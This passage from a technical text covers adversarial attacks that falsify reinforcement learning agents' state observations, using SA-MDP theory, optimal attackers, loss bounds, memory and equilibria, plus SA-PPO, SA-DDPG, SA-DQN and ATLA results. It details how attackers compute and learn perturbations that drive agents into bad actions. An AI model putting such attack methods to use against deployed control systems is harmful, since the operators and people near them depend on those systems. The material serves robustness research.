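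A POMDP comes closer, because once the attacker commits to a fixed rule $\nu$, the agent faces a POMDP, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The best policy is to trust the scanner if it mislabels one parcel in ten at random, for a value of 9, and to assume the opposite label if it swaps every one, for a value of 10.

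But once the robot does the opposite of what the scanner indicates, the SA-MDP attacker can reduce the robot's value to 0 again by leaving the labels unchanged. If the two sides take turns choosing their best reply, their choices cycle. The robot trusts the scanner, the attacker swaps the labels, the robot reverses its choices, the attacker stops swapping, and the robot trusts the scanner again. Each of the robot's replies has a value of 10 until the attacker responds.

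In the PR-MDP, taking turns in this way converges to the robust value. A fixed attacker leaves the agent with an ordinary MDP in that model, but with a POMDP in the SA-MDP. A POMDP is usually harder to solve because the best policy may depend on past observations.

### The worst attacker for a fixed policy

Finding the worst attacker for a given policy is much easier than finding a good policy. With $Q_V(s,a)$ as before, the reward of one action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, the Bellman operator for a fixed policy is

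$$(T^{\pi}_{B}V)(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q_V(s,a)$$

The attacker works out how the agent would act on each permitted observation and picks the one that leads to the worst consequences in the true state. The worst-case value $V^{\pi}_{B}$ is the only function left unchanged by the operator that this choice defines.

The false state belongs in the policy and the true state in $Q_V$. An attacker that instead looks for a false state with a low value, such as the edge of a loading ramp, may achieve nothing. A robot given this false state brakes, which is harmless if it is actually in the middle of an aisle. Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in the gradient step of an earlier attack and corrected it before using that attack as a baseline.

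Repeated application of the operator converges because each application brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose $V$ and $W$ differ by at most 1 in every state. For any given false state, the rewards and probabilities on the right-hand side are the same for both guesses, so the two results differ by at most $\gamma$. Taking the minimum can't widen this gap, since the lowest of several numbers can't move further than the number that moves most. In general,

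$$\lVert T^{\pi}_{B}V-T^{\pi}_{B}W\rVert_{\infty}\le\gamma\,\lVert V-W\rVert_{\infty}$$

An operator with this property is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess. The attacker always swaps the label, so the robot that follows the scanner 80% of the time has a 20% chance of a reward. Starting from 0, the guesses are 0.2, 0.38, 0.542 and so on, approaching 2.

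From this, Zhang and colleagues derive an algorithm that sweeps through the states, trying every false state in each $B(s)$, until no value changes by more than a chosen threshold. The threshold should be small, because the remaining error can be up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the last change. At $\gamma=0.99$ that factor is 99, so stopping at a change of 0.01 could leave an error of almost 1. The algorithm also requires a finite list of states and false states, so it can't be used with camera images or on most robots.

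### The attacker's own decision problem

The same equation can be read from the attacker's side. If the agent's policy never changes, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. It then faces an ordinary MDP with the same states and discount factor, in which its "actions" are the observations it can show:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat R(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)R(s,a)$$

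The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The published formula looks more complicated because Zhang and colleagues also let rewards depend on the next state, so they have to average over the actions that could have led to it.

An ordinary MDP offers the same actions in every state, but the attacker may show only states in $B(s)$. The proof therefore lets the attacker show any state but penalizes states outside $B(s)$ enough that showing one never benefits the attacker. In the parcel example, an attacker that obeys the rule gets at least −10 in total, and one that breaks it gets at most 0 from later steps, so any penalty greater than 10 is enough.

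Because the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, under the usual conditions some deterministic attacker is optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues define their attacker as deterministic and dependent only on the current state, and they leave other kinds to future work. This restriction doesn't weaken the attacker against a fixed stationary policy, because neither memory nor randomness helps in an MDP. It may matter against an agent that has memory.

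Attackers with other goals fit the same construction. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) applies it to agents that must keep a safety cost low while collecting reward. It builds one MDP for an attacker that tries to raise the cost and another for one that tries to raise the reward, and finds a deterministic optimal attacker for each. Raising the reward can also make an agent unsafe. For example, a delivery robot can often earn more by driving faster than is safe.

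The construction also makes it possible to search for the worst attack by training the attacker with any reinforcement learning algorithm. This requires running the agent but not inspecting its network. The agent's value under the trained attacker is only an upper bound on its worst-case value, as with policy iteration stopped early in the PR-MDP.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues solved the attacker's MDP for an agent without a neural network in a small grid world. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, which ends the run, and −1 each time it enters a trap. The attacker may show the agent one of the four neighbouring cells instead of the one it occupies. The agent easily reaches the target when it isn't attacked, but enters a trap over and over under the optimal attack. The paper gives the agent's reward under this attack as minus infinity. This must be an undiscounted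 total, because with the stated discount factor of 0.9, the value can't fall below −10 even with a penalty of 1 at every step.

Much of the interest in false observations began with neural networks, where imperceptible changes to an image can completely alter the output. Neither the grid world nor the parcel sorter uses a neural network. Both agents are vulnerable because their policies depend on distinctions that the attacker can erase, so a better network would not have protected them.

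### No policy is best from every state

An ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, calls such a policy uniformly optimal. Robust MDPs with convex rectangular uncertainty sets also have one. For the SA-MDP, Zhang and colleagues prove that deterministic policies can be inadequate and that a uniformly optimal stationary policy may not exist.

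The parcel sorter is an example of both. It has four deterministic policies: trusting the scanner, doing the opposite, always using the shelf and always using the chute. The first two are worth 0 under attack. Each of the other two is worth 5.5 for one kind of parcel and 4.5 for the other. The coin toss is worth 5 for both kinds, and no deterministic policy reaches 5 for both.

Random policies don't solve the problem either. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot uses the shelf when the scanner shows a fragile parcel, and $q$ the probability when it shows a sturdy one. For a fragile parcel, the attacker picks the label that makes the shelf less likely. For a sturdy one, it picks the label that makes the shelf more likely. The worst-case values are

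$$V(\text{fragile})=\min(p,q)+4.5\,(1-|p-q|)$$

$$V(\text{sturdy})=1-\max(p,q)+4.5\,(1-|p-q|)$$

They add up to $10\,(1-|p-q|)$, which is never more than 10. The highest value a stationary policy can guarantee is 5.5 for a fragile parcel and 5.5 for a sturdy one. No stationary policy is best in both states, because its two values would have to add up to 11.

The formulas also show that any policy with $p\neq q$ does worse under attack than some policy that ignores the scanner. Among policies that ignore it, increasing $p$ raises the value of one state by exactly as much as it lowers the value of the other.

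The trade-off arises because the agent can't choose its actions separately for each true state. It must respond to "fragile" in the same way for every parcel that can appear fragile. Adding a maximum over policies to the Bellman equation, as one would for a robust MDP, would allow a different policy in each true state. The maximum would be reached by "always use the shelf" in the fragile state and "always use the chute" in the sturdy state, giving a value of 10 in both. The robot could achieve both values only if it knew which parcel it was holding.

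In the parcel example, the starting state affects only the first reward, so the conflict is mild. Zhang and colleagues use an example with three states and $\gamma=0.99$, where the starting state can affect rewards forever. Always choosing the first action is worth 0 from one state and 100 from the other two, while choosing by coin toss is worth 50 from all three. Their listed rewards don't match their listed transitions, so recalculating the values from the printed definition gives different numbers. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) rework the example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* and show that the conflict remains even if the agent can remember past observations.

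These results show only that a best stationary policy may not exist. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that a deterministic one exists under a consistency assumption, roughly that the true state and the state the attacker shows have the same optimal action. The ordinary optimal policy is then already robust, because the action it takes on the false observation is also optimal in the true state.

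The parcel sorter violates this assumption as badly as possible. A robot driving down a long aisle mostly satisfies it, since going straight ahead is right even if its position reading is ten centimetres off. But the assumption always fails near the places where the robot has to turn. If every position on a continuous route had the same single best action as all positions within ten centimetres, the whole route would have one best action. The paper argues that states where the assumption fails are rare in real environments, but an attack in a rare state can still do a lot of harm if the robot has to pass through it. The assumption also suits a short list of actions better than continuous torques, because the best torque usually changes a little with every change in position.

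### A bound on the lost value

Even without a best policy, one can limit how much a given policy loses. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss by how much a false observation can change the agent's action probabilities:

$$\max_{s}\Big\{V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi}_{B}(s)\Big\}\le C\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$$C=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max_{s,a}|R(s,a)|$$

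$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. If the robot uses the shelf with probability 0.8 when it observes one label and 0.2 when it observes the other, the distance between its two action distributions is 0.6.

A deceived agent behaves like an agent with another policy in the same MDP, so the proof only needs a limit on how far the values of two ordinary policies can differ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a paper about improving a policy in small, safe steps, had already provided one. It accounts for the rewards that the changed actions earn directly and for the different states to which those actions lead. The denominator contains $(1-\gamma)^2$ because an attacker can cause a mistake at every step, and each mistake can affect all later rewards.

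The published constant is slightly too small. Achiam and colleagues divide the first part by $1-\gamma$, and the SA-MDP proof leaves out that division. Restoring it gives

$$C'=\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A small example shows that the correction is necessary. A robot receives a reward of 1 at every step until it drives off a ledge, and −1 at that step and every later one. With true observations it never drives off, but one permitted false observation makes it do so with probability 0.01 at each step where it sees that observation. At $\gamma=0.9$, an attacker that always shows this observation lowers the robot's value from 10 to about 8.165. The loss of 1.835 exceeds the published bound of $182\times0.01=1.82$ but is within the corrected bound of 2.

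For long tasks, the difference between the published and corrected constants hardly matters. At $\gamma=0.99$, the published constant is 19,802 times the largest reward and the corrected one is 20,000 times. A policy's value must lie between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so an attack can reduce it by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is informative only if it falls below this limit, which requires a distance of less than about 0.01 (exactly $1-\gamma$ with the corrected constant). This means that a false observation can change the probability of any action by no more than one percentage point, anywhere in the state space.

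The published bound is loose because it assumes that every changed action does as much damage as possible. In the parcel example, a misplaced parcel has no effect on the next one, so the loss in either state is at most 10 times the distance, whereas the bound is 182 times the distance. For the robot that follows the scanner 80% of the time, the actual loss is 6 and could never exceed 8, but the bound is about 109.

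The bound also takes its maximum over all states, so one sensitive state can make it useless even if the agent never goes there. The result of Achiam and colleagues uses an average over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. An engineer could estimate that average from runs without an attacker, and it would often be much smaller than the maximum.

For deterministic policies, the total variation distance is either 0 or 1. If a false reading changes a controller's torque from 0.50 to 0.51, the distance is 1 and the bound becomes uninformative. The bound can therefore certify a deterministic policy only if the policy's action is constant within each $B(s)$.

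The bound can still guide training. If an agent's action probabilities vary little within each $B(s)$, an attacker can do little harm by falsifying the state, and regularisers based on this idea penalise such variation. A policy with little variation can still be poor, though. The coin toss has a distance of 0 and loses nothing to any attacker, but it earns only half the reward the robot could get when the scanner reports the true state.

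## What counts as the best policy when observations may be false

Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal only if it is best in every state, so by their definition the parcel robot has no optimal policy. Later work weakens the definition in several ways.

The simplest change is to fix the probabilities of the starting states and maximise the average worst-case value. If the first parcel is fragile with probability 0.7, always using the shelf is worth 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 5.2, and no stationary policy is worth more. If both kinds are equally likely, every stationary policy that ignores the scanner is worth 5. The best policy now depends on the starting probabilities, so a designer who gets them wrong may pick the wrong policy.

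### Letting the agent remember

Kaplowitz and colleagues let the attacker and the agent base their choices on everything they have seen since the start, and either may choose at random. The attacker still reports a state before the agent acts, and it also sees the agent's actions. The agent sees only the reports and its own actions, not the true states or its rewards.

A three-state example shows why memory helps. The attacker can make two of the states look alike, though they require opposite actions. It can't disguise the third, which gives no reward and always leads to the same one of the other two. An agent that remembers seeing the third state can therefore identify the next state, whatever it observes there.

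The paper doesn't calculate values for this example, but a version with parcels is easy to solve. Suppose a divider, a fragile parcel and a sturdy parcel repeatedly pass along the belt in that order. The attacker can change the labels of the parcels but can't disguise the divider. A robot with memory puts the first parcel after each divider on the shelf and the next one in the chute, so it gets both rewards in every round. A memoryless robot can count on only one reward per round, because the attacker can show the same label for both parcels. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a divider at the start, the robot with memory gets 6.3 and the best memoryless robot gets 3.3.

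However, allowing memory does not guarantee that some policy is best from every start. In the original parcel example, each parcel is independent of the ones before it, so the robot has nothing useful to remember. Suppose the attacker always shows "fragile", and the robot uses the shelf for the first parcel with probability $x$. The robot then gets at most $4.5+x$ if that parcel is fragile and at most $5.5-x$ if it is sturdy. These bounds add up to 10, so no policy, with or without memory, can guarantee 5.5 in both cases.

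Kaplowitz and colleagues prove the same result for the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues. In that example, always taking action 1 earns no reward from state 1 and the maximum reward from state 3. A policy that is best from both starting states must keep taking action 1 in state 3 but switch to action 2 at some point in state 1. The attacker can report state 1 in both cases, so the agent can't know whether to switch. This proof relies on the agent not seeing its rewards, because a single reward would reveal which of the two states it is in. The parcel argument holds even if the robot sees its rewards.

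### Equilibrium between two players with memory

With a fixed start, the agent has a best policy. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that a policy with full memory maximises the worst-case value exactly when it is part of a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that such a policy exists if the sets of states, actions and reports are finite.

In a task with a fixed number of steps, each side has finitely many plans, each of which specifies a choice for every possible history. If both sides draw a plan at random, the expected reward is linear in each side's probabilities, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium. A player that remembers everything can produce the same behaviour by randomising at each step instead of drawing a whole plan. The result extends to endless tasks because discounting makes distant rewards negligible.

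A player without memory can't always make that last conversion, so it may matter which side commits first. A two-step example in the paper shows this, although the paper uses it for a different point. The agent first picks A or B. After A, the state is 2 or 3 with equal probability, and after B it is 1 or 2. The attacker can report the true state, or report state 1 as 2, state 2 as 3, and state 3 as 1. The agent then either gambles, which earns a reward of 2 in state 2 and −2 elsewhere, or picks a safer action, which earns −1 in state 2 and at most 0 elsewhere.

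An attacker with memory reports "3" every time after A and "2" every time after B. The reports then contain no information, so the agent can do no better than gamble, which gives it an average of 0. A memoryless attacker must treat state 2 the same way after A as after B. If this attacker commits to its best rule and the agent responds, the agent gets 0.25.

Kaplowitz and colleagues give 0.25 as the value when neither side has memory and conclude that an attacker with memory leaves the agent worse off. But a memoryless agent that has to commit first can guarantee at most 0, by always gambling. The memoryless policy that the paper lists as the agent's equilibrium strategy guarantees only −1.5, because the attacker can respond by reporting state 2 as 3 and state 3 as 1.

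Giving both the agent and the attacker memory never lowers the return the agent can guarantee. The agent can still use any memoryless policy, and memory does not help an attacker against a fixed memoryless policy.

### Computing an approximate equilibrium

Kaplowitz and colleagues compute these policies by converting the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable game, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only part. An algorithm for such games already existed, but it requires both players to move at once, so the conversion splits each step in two. The attacker chooses a report in the first half and the agent acts in the second, and in each half the other player has only a dummy move. The discount factor becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$ per half-step, and rescaling the rewards keeps every policy's value the same.

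The algorithm, heuristic search value iteration, works with beliefs, which are the probabilities of the true states given what the agent has seen. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief. It explores the sequences of actions and reports for which the gap between the bounds matters most, and narrows the gap by solving small linear programs. It stops when the gap at the initial belief is at most $\epsilon$, which here is a tolerance, not the attacker's budget. The resulting policies form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone.

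The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task, and so does the running time. The table gives results for random games with four actions, solved to within 0.01.

| Steps | States | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 37 minutes |

The paper estimates that every two extra steps multiply the time by 20 to 30, but going from eight steps to ten multiplied it by 42. Memory is the tighter limit, since the ten-step game needed 8.6 gigabytes.

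The most realistic test used the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions, one every 30 frames. In the standard game, the agent could play optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions, whatever the screen showed, so false observations could do no harm. The researchers therefore searched for two starting situations with very similar screens and made them equally likely, to give the attacker something to exploit.

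The agent's value was 0.857 without an attack, 0.817 under attack when both sides had memory, and about 0.759 under attack when neither did. Memory therefore recovered about three fifths of the value that the agent lost without it. The memoryless figure is approximate. The researchers also chose starting situations in which the attack would matter, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. The program solved this game in only two seconds because it could merge the game's many equivalent situations.

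### Committing first, and attacks on several channels

An agent that fixes its policy before the attacker chooses is the leader in a Stackelberg game. The attacker, as the follower, sees this policy and picks its best response. Responses that are equally good for the follower may not be equally good for the leader. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, from a weak version, in which it breaks them against the leader.

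In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) define the best defence as a weak Stackelberg solution. They argue against preparing for one known attack, because an attacker could lie about its method to lure the agent into a policy the attacker can exploit, such as doing the opposite of what the parcel scanner indicates.

If the attacker only wants to minimise the agent's reward, the strong, weak and Nash solutions all have the same value, so the agent loses nothing by committing to a policy first. This holds only if the agent can randomise and use its memory, and the attacker learns only the probabilities in advance. The solutions can differ in value if the attacker has another goal, such as making the agent follow a particular policy.

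Their framework covers attacks on any combination of the true state, the observation, the agent's action and the reward. Within each step, the attacker can change these in that order. At each point, the attacker is limited to a set of permitted changes, much as it is by $B(s)$ in the SA-MDP.

For a fixed agent policy, the attacker again faces an ordinary MDP. The MDP's state records what has happened so far within the current step, and each of the four changes is a separate move. The attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time if the number of possible rewards is finite or if the attacker can't change the reward. If the agent has memory, the attacker's state must include the history the agent remembers, so the computation grows with the size of the agent's policy.

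Finding a defence is much harder. It amounts to solving a turn-based game in which the agent sees only observations that may be false. McMahan and colleagues show that computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, and that restricting both sides to memoryless policies doesn't help. The problem is hard even when the attack is fixed and known, because the agent then faces a POMDP.

The problem becomes tractable if the attacker cannot alter observations and the agent otherwise sees the true state. An optimal stationary defence against an attacker that minimises reward can then be computed in polynomial time, again provided that there are finitely many rewards or the attacker cannot alter them. The same is true for attackers with other goals if the task has a fixed number of steps. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, finding the attacker's best response to each possible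 action and then choosing the agent's best action.

This result doesn't apply directly to the NR-MDP, because the attacker in this framework sees the agent's action before changing it. In the aisle example with $\alpha=0.2$, such an attacker would limit the agent to 0.36 instead of 0.64, and randomising would not help. In the PR-MDP, it makes no difference whether the attacker sees the action first.

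McMahan and colleagues also tested their method on a 10 by 10 grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored areas. The ordinary optimal policy was worth 3 without an attack, −100 under the best attack on observations and −160 under the best attack on actions. The robust policy took a path between the two areas and was still worth 3 under the strongest attack. It lost no value because this safe path was as short as the ordinary one. An agent that started inside one of the areas would not have had that option.

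### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* makes the consistency assumption that every state in $B(s)$ has the same optimal actions as $s$. Under this assumption, an attack does not lower the value of the ordinary optimal policy. No other policy can have a higher worst-case value in any state, because none has a higher value even without an attack. The paper concludes that an agent need not give up any natural return to be robust.

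The parcel example violates the assumption in both states. The assumption would hold if the attacker could show only the true label, but then there would be no attack.

This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because every SA-MDP without a best policy violates the assumption. Researchers still disagree about how often real tasks satisfy that assumption.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, turn the assumption into a separate model, the intrinsic SA-MDP, in which the attacker may show only those states in $B(s)$ that have the same optimal actions as $s$. They claim that this model differs negligibly from the SA-MDP in complex tasks. But the restriction removes exactly the attacks that cause the conflict, and a real attacker need not obey it.

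The earlier paper supports the claim by estimating that the exceptional states make up a fraction of the state space of order $\epsilon^d$, where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $d$ is the number of dimensions. That fraction would be tiny for camera images, which have thousands of dimensions. However, the estimate is right only if the best action changes at isolated points. If it changes along a line across a warehouse floor, the exceptional states form a strip of width $2\epsilon$. If the line is 10 metres long, the floor is 100 square metres and the budget is 10 centimetres, the strip covers 2% of the floor, while a single-point estimate would give 0.03%.

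The paper explains that trained agents are easy to fool, even if the ordinary optimal policy is robust, because training usually minimises the average error of the value estimates. A network with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong at isolated points, and if these are scattered densely enough, the attacker will find one within reach of almost every true state. Instead minimising the largest error, the "infinity-error" of the title, rules out such points.

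Its experiments on Atari games support this explanation. The attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. In RoadRunner, an agent trained on the average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under a gradient-based attack. An agent trained on an approximation of the largest error scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 with one. In Freeway, an agent trained the second way scored 33.3 without an attack and 33.2 with one.

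In the Freeway experiment of Kaplowitz and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker had a somewhat larger budget, equivalent to about 2.7 brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly, and lowered the value of even the best agent with memory by about 5%. If the consistency assumption had held, the attack would not have lowered an optimal agent's value. So the assumption can be nearly true of a game at one budget and fail at a slightly larger one, at least from starting situations chosen for their similarity.

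Suppose a finer scanner measures each parcel's stiffness on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and parcels below 0.5 are fragile. The attacker can shift the reading by 0.02, so the assumption fails only for the 4% of parcels with stiffness between 0.48 and 0.52. A robot that uses the shelf for readings below 0.5 makes no mistakes without an attack and misplaces these 4% under the worst attack.

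The attacker can raise true stiffness values between 0.46 and 0.5 by 0.02 and lower those between 0.5 and 0.54 by the same amount. The robot then can't tell fragile parcels from sturdy ones in 8% of cases, and it gets half of those wrong whatever policy it uses. The ordinary policy is therefore the best on average both with and without an attack, even though the assumption doesn't quite hold. It isn't the best for every parcel, since a threshold of 0.52 would protect a fragile parcel with a stiffness of 0.49.

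This agreement depends on both mistakes carrying the same penalty. If the penalty is 3 for putting a fragile parcel in the chute and 1 for putting a sturdy one on the shelf, a robot using the ordinary threshold of 0.5 loses 0.08 per parcel under the worst attack. Raising the threshold to 0.52 cuts that loss to 0.04, but the robot then loses 0.02 per parcel when nobody attacks.

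## Training against false observations and what the tests found

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound on the lost value into a training penalty. The agent minimises its learning algorithm's usual loss plus $\kappa\,\mathcal R$, where $\mathcal R$ measures how far a false observation can change the agent's action and $\kappa$ is the penalty's weight. They added the penalty to three standard algorithms to get SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

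### From the bound to a penalty

The bound depends on the most sensitive state in the state space, which nobody can find for a large network, so the penalty instead adds up the sensitivity of the states in each training batch.

PPO draws its action from a normal distribution. A network supplies the mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The total variation distance between two such distributions is awkward to compute, but it is never more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. With equal covariances this divergence has a simple form, and SA-PPO penalises its largest value in each $B(s)$:

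$$\mathcal R_{\text{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Suppose a false reading moves the warehouse robot's mean torque from 0.50 to 0.56, and the standard deviation is 0.1. The divergence is $\tfrac12\times0.6^2=0.18$, which limits the total variation distance to 0.3. The actual distance is 0.24. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound on the lost value is informative only when this distance is below about 0.01, which requires the mean torque to move by no more than 0.0025. The penalty trains the agent to change its actions less in response to false readings, but a trained agent will rarely be steady enough for the bound to guarantee anything.

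DDPG's policy is deterministic, so the distance is 1 whenever the action changes at all. Zhang and colleagues get round this by imagining normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on the action. The distance then grows smoothly, in proportion to the change in the action when that change is small:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DDPG}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac1\sigma\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\rVert_2$$

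The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is twice what the usual definition of total variation gives. This doesn't affect training, because $\kappa$ rescales the penalty anyway.

DQN estimates a value for each action on a finite list and picks the highest, so a false observation either changes its choice or does not. If $a^*(s)$ is the choice in the true state, the penalty is

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

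With $c=0.1$, the term adds 0.4 if another action's value exceeds that of $a^*(s)$ by 0.4 in some false state. Once the value of $a^*(s)$ exceeds every other action's by more than 0.1 in every false state, the term stays at −0.1 and no longer affects training.

None of the three penalties depends on the consequences of a changed action, so a false reading that makes the robot swerve in an empty aisle counts as much as one that makes it swerve off a ledge.

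Each penalty also requires a search for the worst false state. In SA-PPO, ordinary gradient ascent cannot start from the true state, because the change in the action and its gradient are both zero there. Langevin steps add noise that moves the search away from that point, but a short search can miss the worst false state and underestimate the penalty. Convex relaxation instead places simpler bounds on each nonlinear unit of the network and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the true maximum, which training then lowers. Calculating this upper bound takes only a constant factor longer than evaluating the network, but a loose bound can make the agent steadier than it needs to be.

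### What the test attacks aim for

A critic attack looks for a false observation that leads the agent to an action with a low estimated value in the true state, so its strength depends on how accurate the critic is. PPO's critic estimates the values of states, not actions, so the attack on PPO looks for a false state with a low value instead. This is the mistake described earlier, and the resulting attack is weak. On Walker2d, it lowered ordinary PPO's return only from 4,620 to 4,589.

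Zhang and colleagues proposed two stronger attacks. Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the finished policy, with a penalty that keeps the critic's estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. It then chooses false observations that lead the agent to actions this critic rates poorly. This attack lowered the same Walker2d agent's score to 914. The maximal action difference attack ignores value and changes the action as much as possible. The penalty used to train regularised agents limits this same change, so they should do well against this attack, and a good score against it is weaker evidence that they can resist others.

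An attacker can also learn by reinforcement learning, with the agent's total return as the quantity to lower.

### The results of 2020

The tests of SA-PPO used three simulated robots. The attacker could shift every normalised reading by up to 0.075 on Hopper and Humanoid and by up to 0.05 on Walker2d. Each cell of the table gives the natural return, followed by the lowest return under any of five attacks. The adversarially trained agents saw attacked observations in half their training steps.

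| Robot | PPO | Adversarial training | SA-PPO, Langevin | SA-PPO, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 733 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

The penalty helped on all three robots, but by very different amounts. Under attack, the Langevin agent lost 8% of its natural return on Humanoid and 60% on Hopper. Its natural return on Humanoid also rose by a quarter. Humanoid's state has 376 dimensions and the robot is hard to train, so the penalty may have both protected the agent and helped it learn. Zhang and colleagues ran SA-PPO with settings that other researchers had tuned for PPO, and tuned only $\kappa$ themselves. They also trained each method at least 15 times, and SA-PPO's median attacked return was higher on every robot.

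Agents given plain adversarial training performed very badly even without an attack. They had trained against the weak critic attack, so this result is little evidence about training against a good attacker. The poor performance may also have depended on the implementation. In the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, an agent trained in a similar way reached a return of 2,755 on Hopper without an attack, though only 291 under attack.

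In the median of 11 training runs, SA-DDPG improved the return under attack on all five robots tested. On Ant, the attack reduced DDPG's return from 1,487 to 142, but reduced that of the Langevin version of SA-DDPG only from 2,186 to 2,007. On the inverted pendulum, DDPG's return fell from 1,000 to 92, while the relaxation version of SA-DDPG stayed at 1,000. The penalty slightly reduced the natural return on Hopper, from 3,302 to 3,068 in the Langevin version.

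In the Atari games, the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. In Pong, the attack cut DQN's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible, while SA-DQN stayed at 21. DQN with adversarial training scored only 10.1 without an attack and still fell to −21 under attack. In Freeway, DQN fell from 34 to 0. SA-DQN with convex relaxation scored 30 with and without an attack, so protection lowered the score without an attack by four points.

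The relaxation can also prove, frame by frame, that no permitted attack changes the agent's action. For SA-DQN it proved this for all frames in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. If this is proven for every frame of a game, the game plays out exactly as it would without an attack, so its score is certified. A single unproven frame invalidates this guarantee, because a different action there may lead to states that were never checked. For this reason, and because the environments are complex, Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to certify the return for most tasks.

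A missing proof doesn't show that an agent is vulnerable. In RoadRunner, the tested agent lost no points under attack (it scored 44,638 without an attack and 44,678 under the longest search), yet more than half of its frames had no proof. Another version of SA-DQN, trained with a gradient search instead of relaxation, also kept its 21 points in Pong under attack, though the method could not certify any of its actions.

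### A stronger attacker

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train an attacker against agents with fixed policies. The SA-PPO agents in the table use the convex relaxation version.

| Robot | PPO: natural | PPO: best earlier attack | PPO: learned attacker | SA-PPO: natural | SA-PPO: best earlier attack | SA-PPO: learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
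| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The earlier attacks made the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop, but the learned attacker made them run backwards. It lowered the supposedly robust agents' return under attack by a further 26% on Ant, 21% on Walker2d, 8% on HalfCheetah and 5% on Hopper, though the Hopper results varied so much between episodes that the 5% figure means little. SA-PPO still beat PPO on every robot under this stronger attack.

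The learned attacker did not find the worst case either. It reduced the SA-PPO agent's return on Walker2d to 2,908. That agent is apparently the one from the 2020 paper, since it has the same natural return and spread. In 2020, a combination of Robust Sarsa and the maximal action difference attack had already reduced its return to 2,076. How close an attacked return comes to the worst case depends on how well the testers tuned their attacks.

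### Alternating training and memory

Zhang and colleagues then put the learned attacker into training. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two steps:

1. Hold the attacker fixed, let the agent act on the false observations, and update the agent with PPO.
2. Hold the agent fixed, and update the attacker with PPO to lower the agent's return.

The agent learns only from what it observed. Giving it the true states during training made the results worse.

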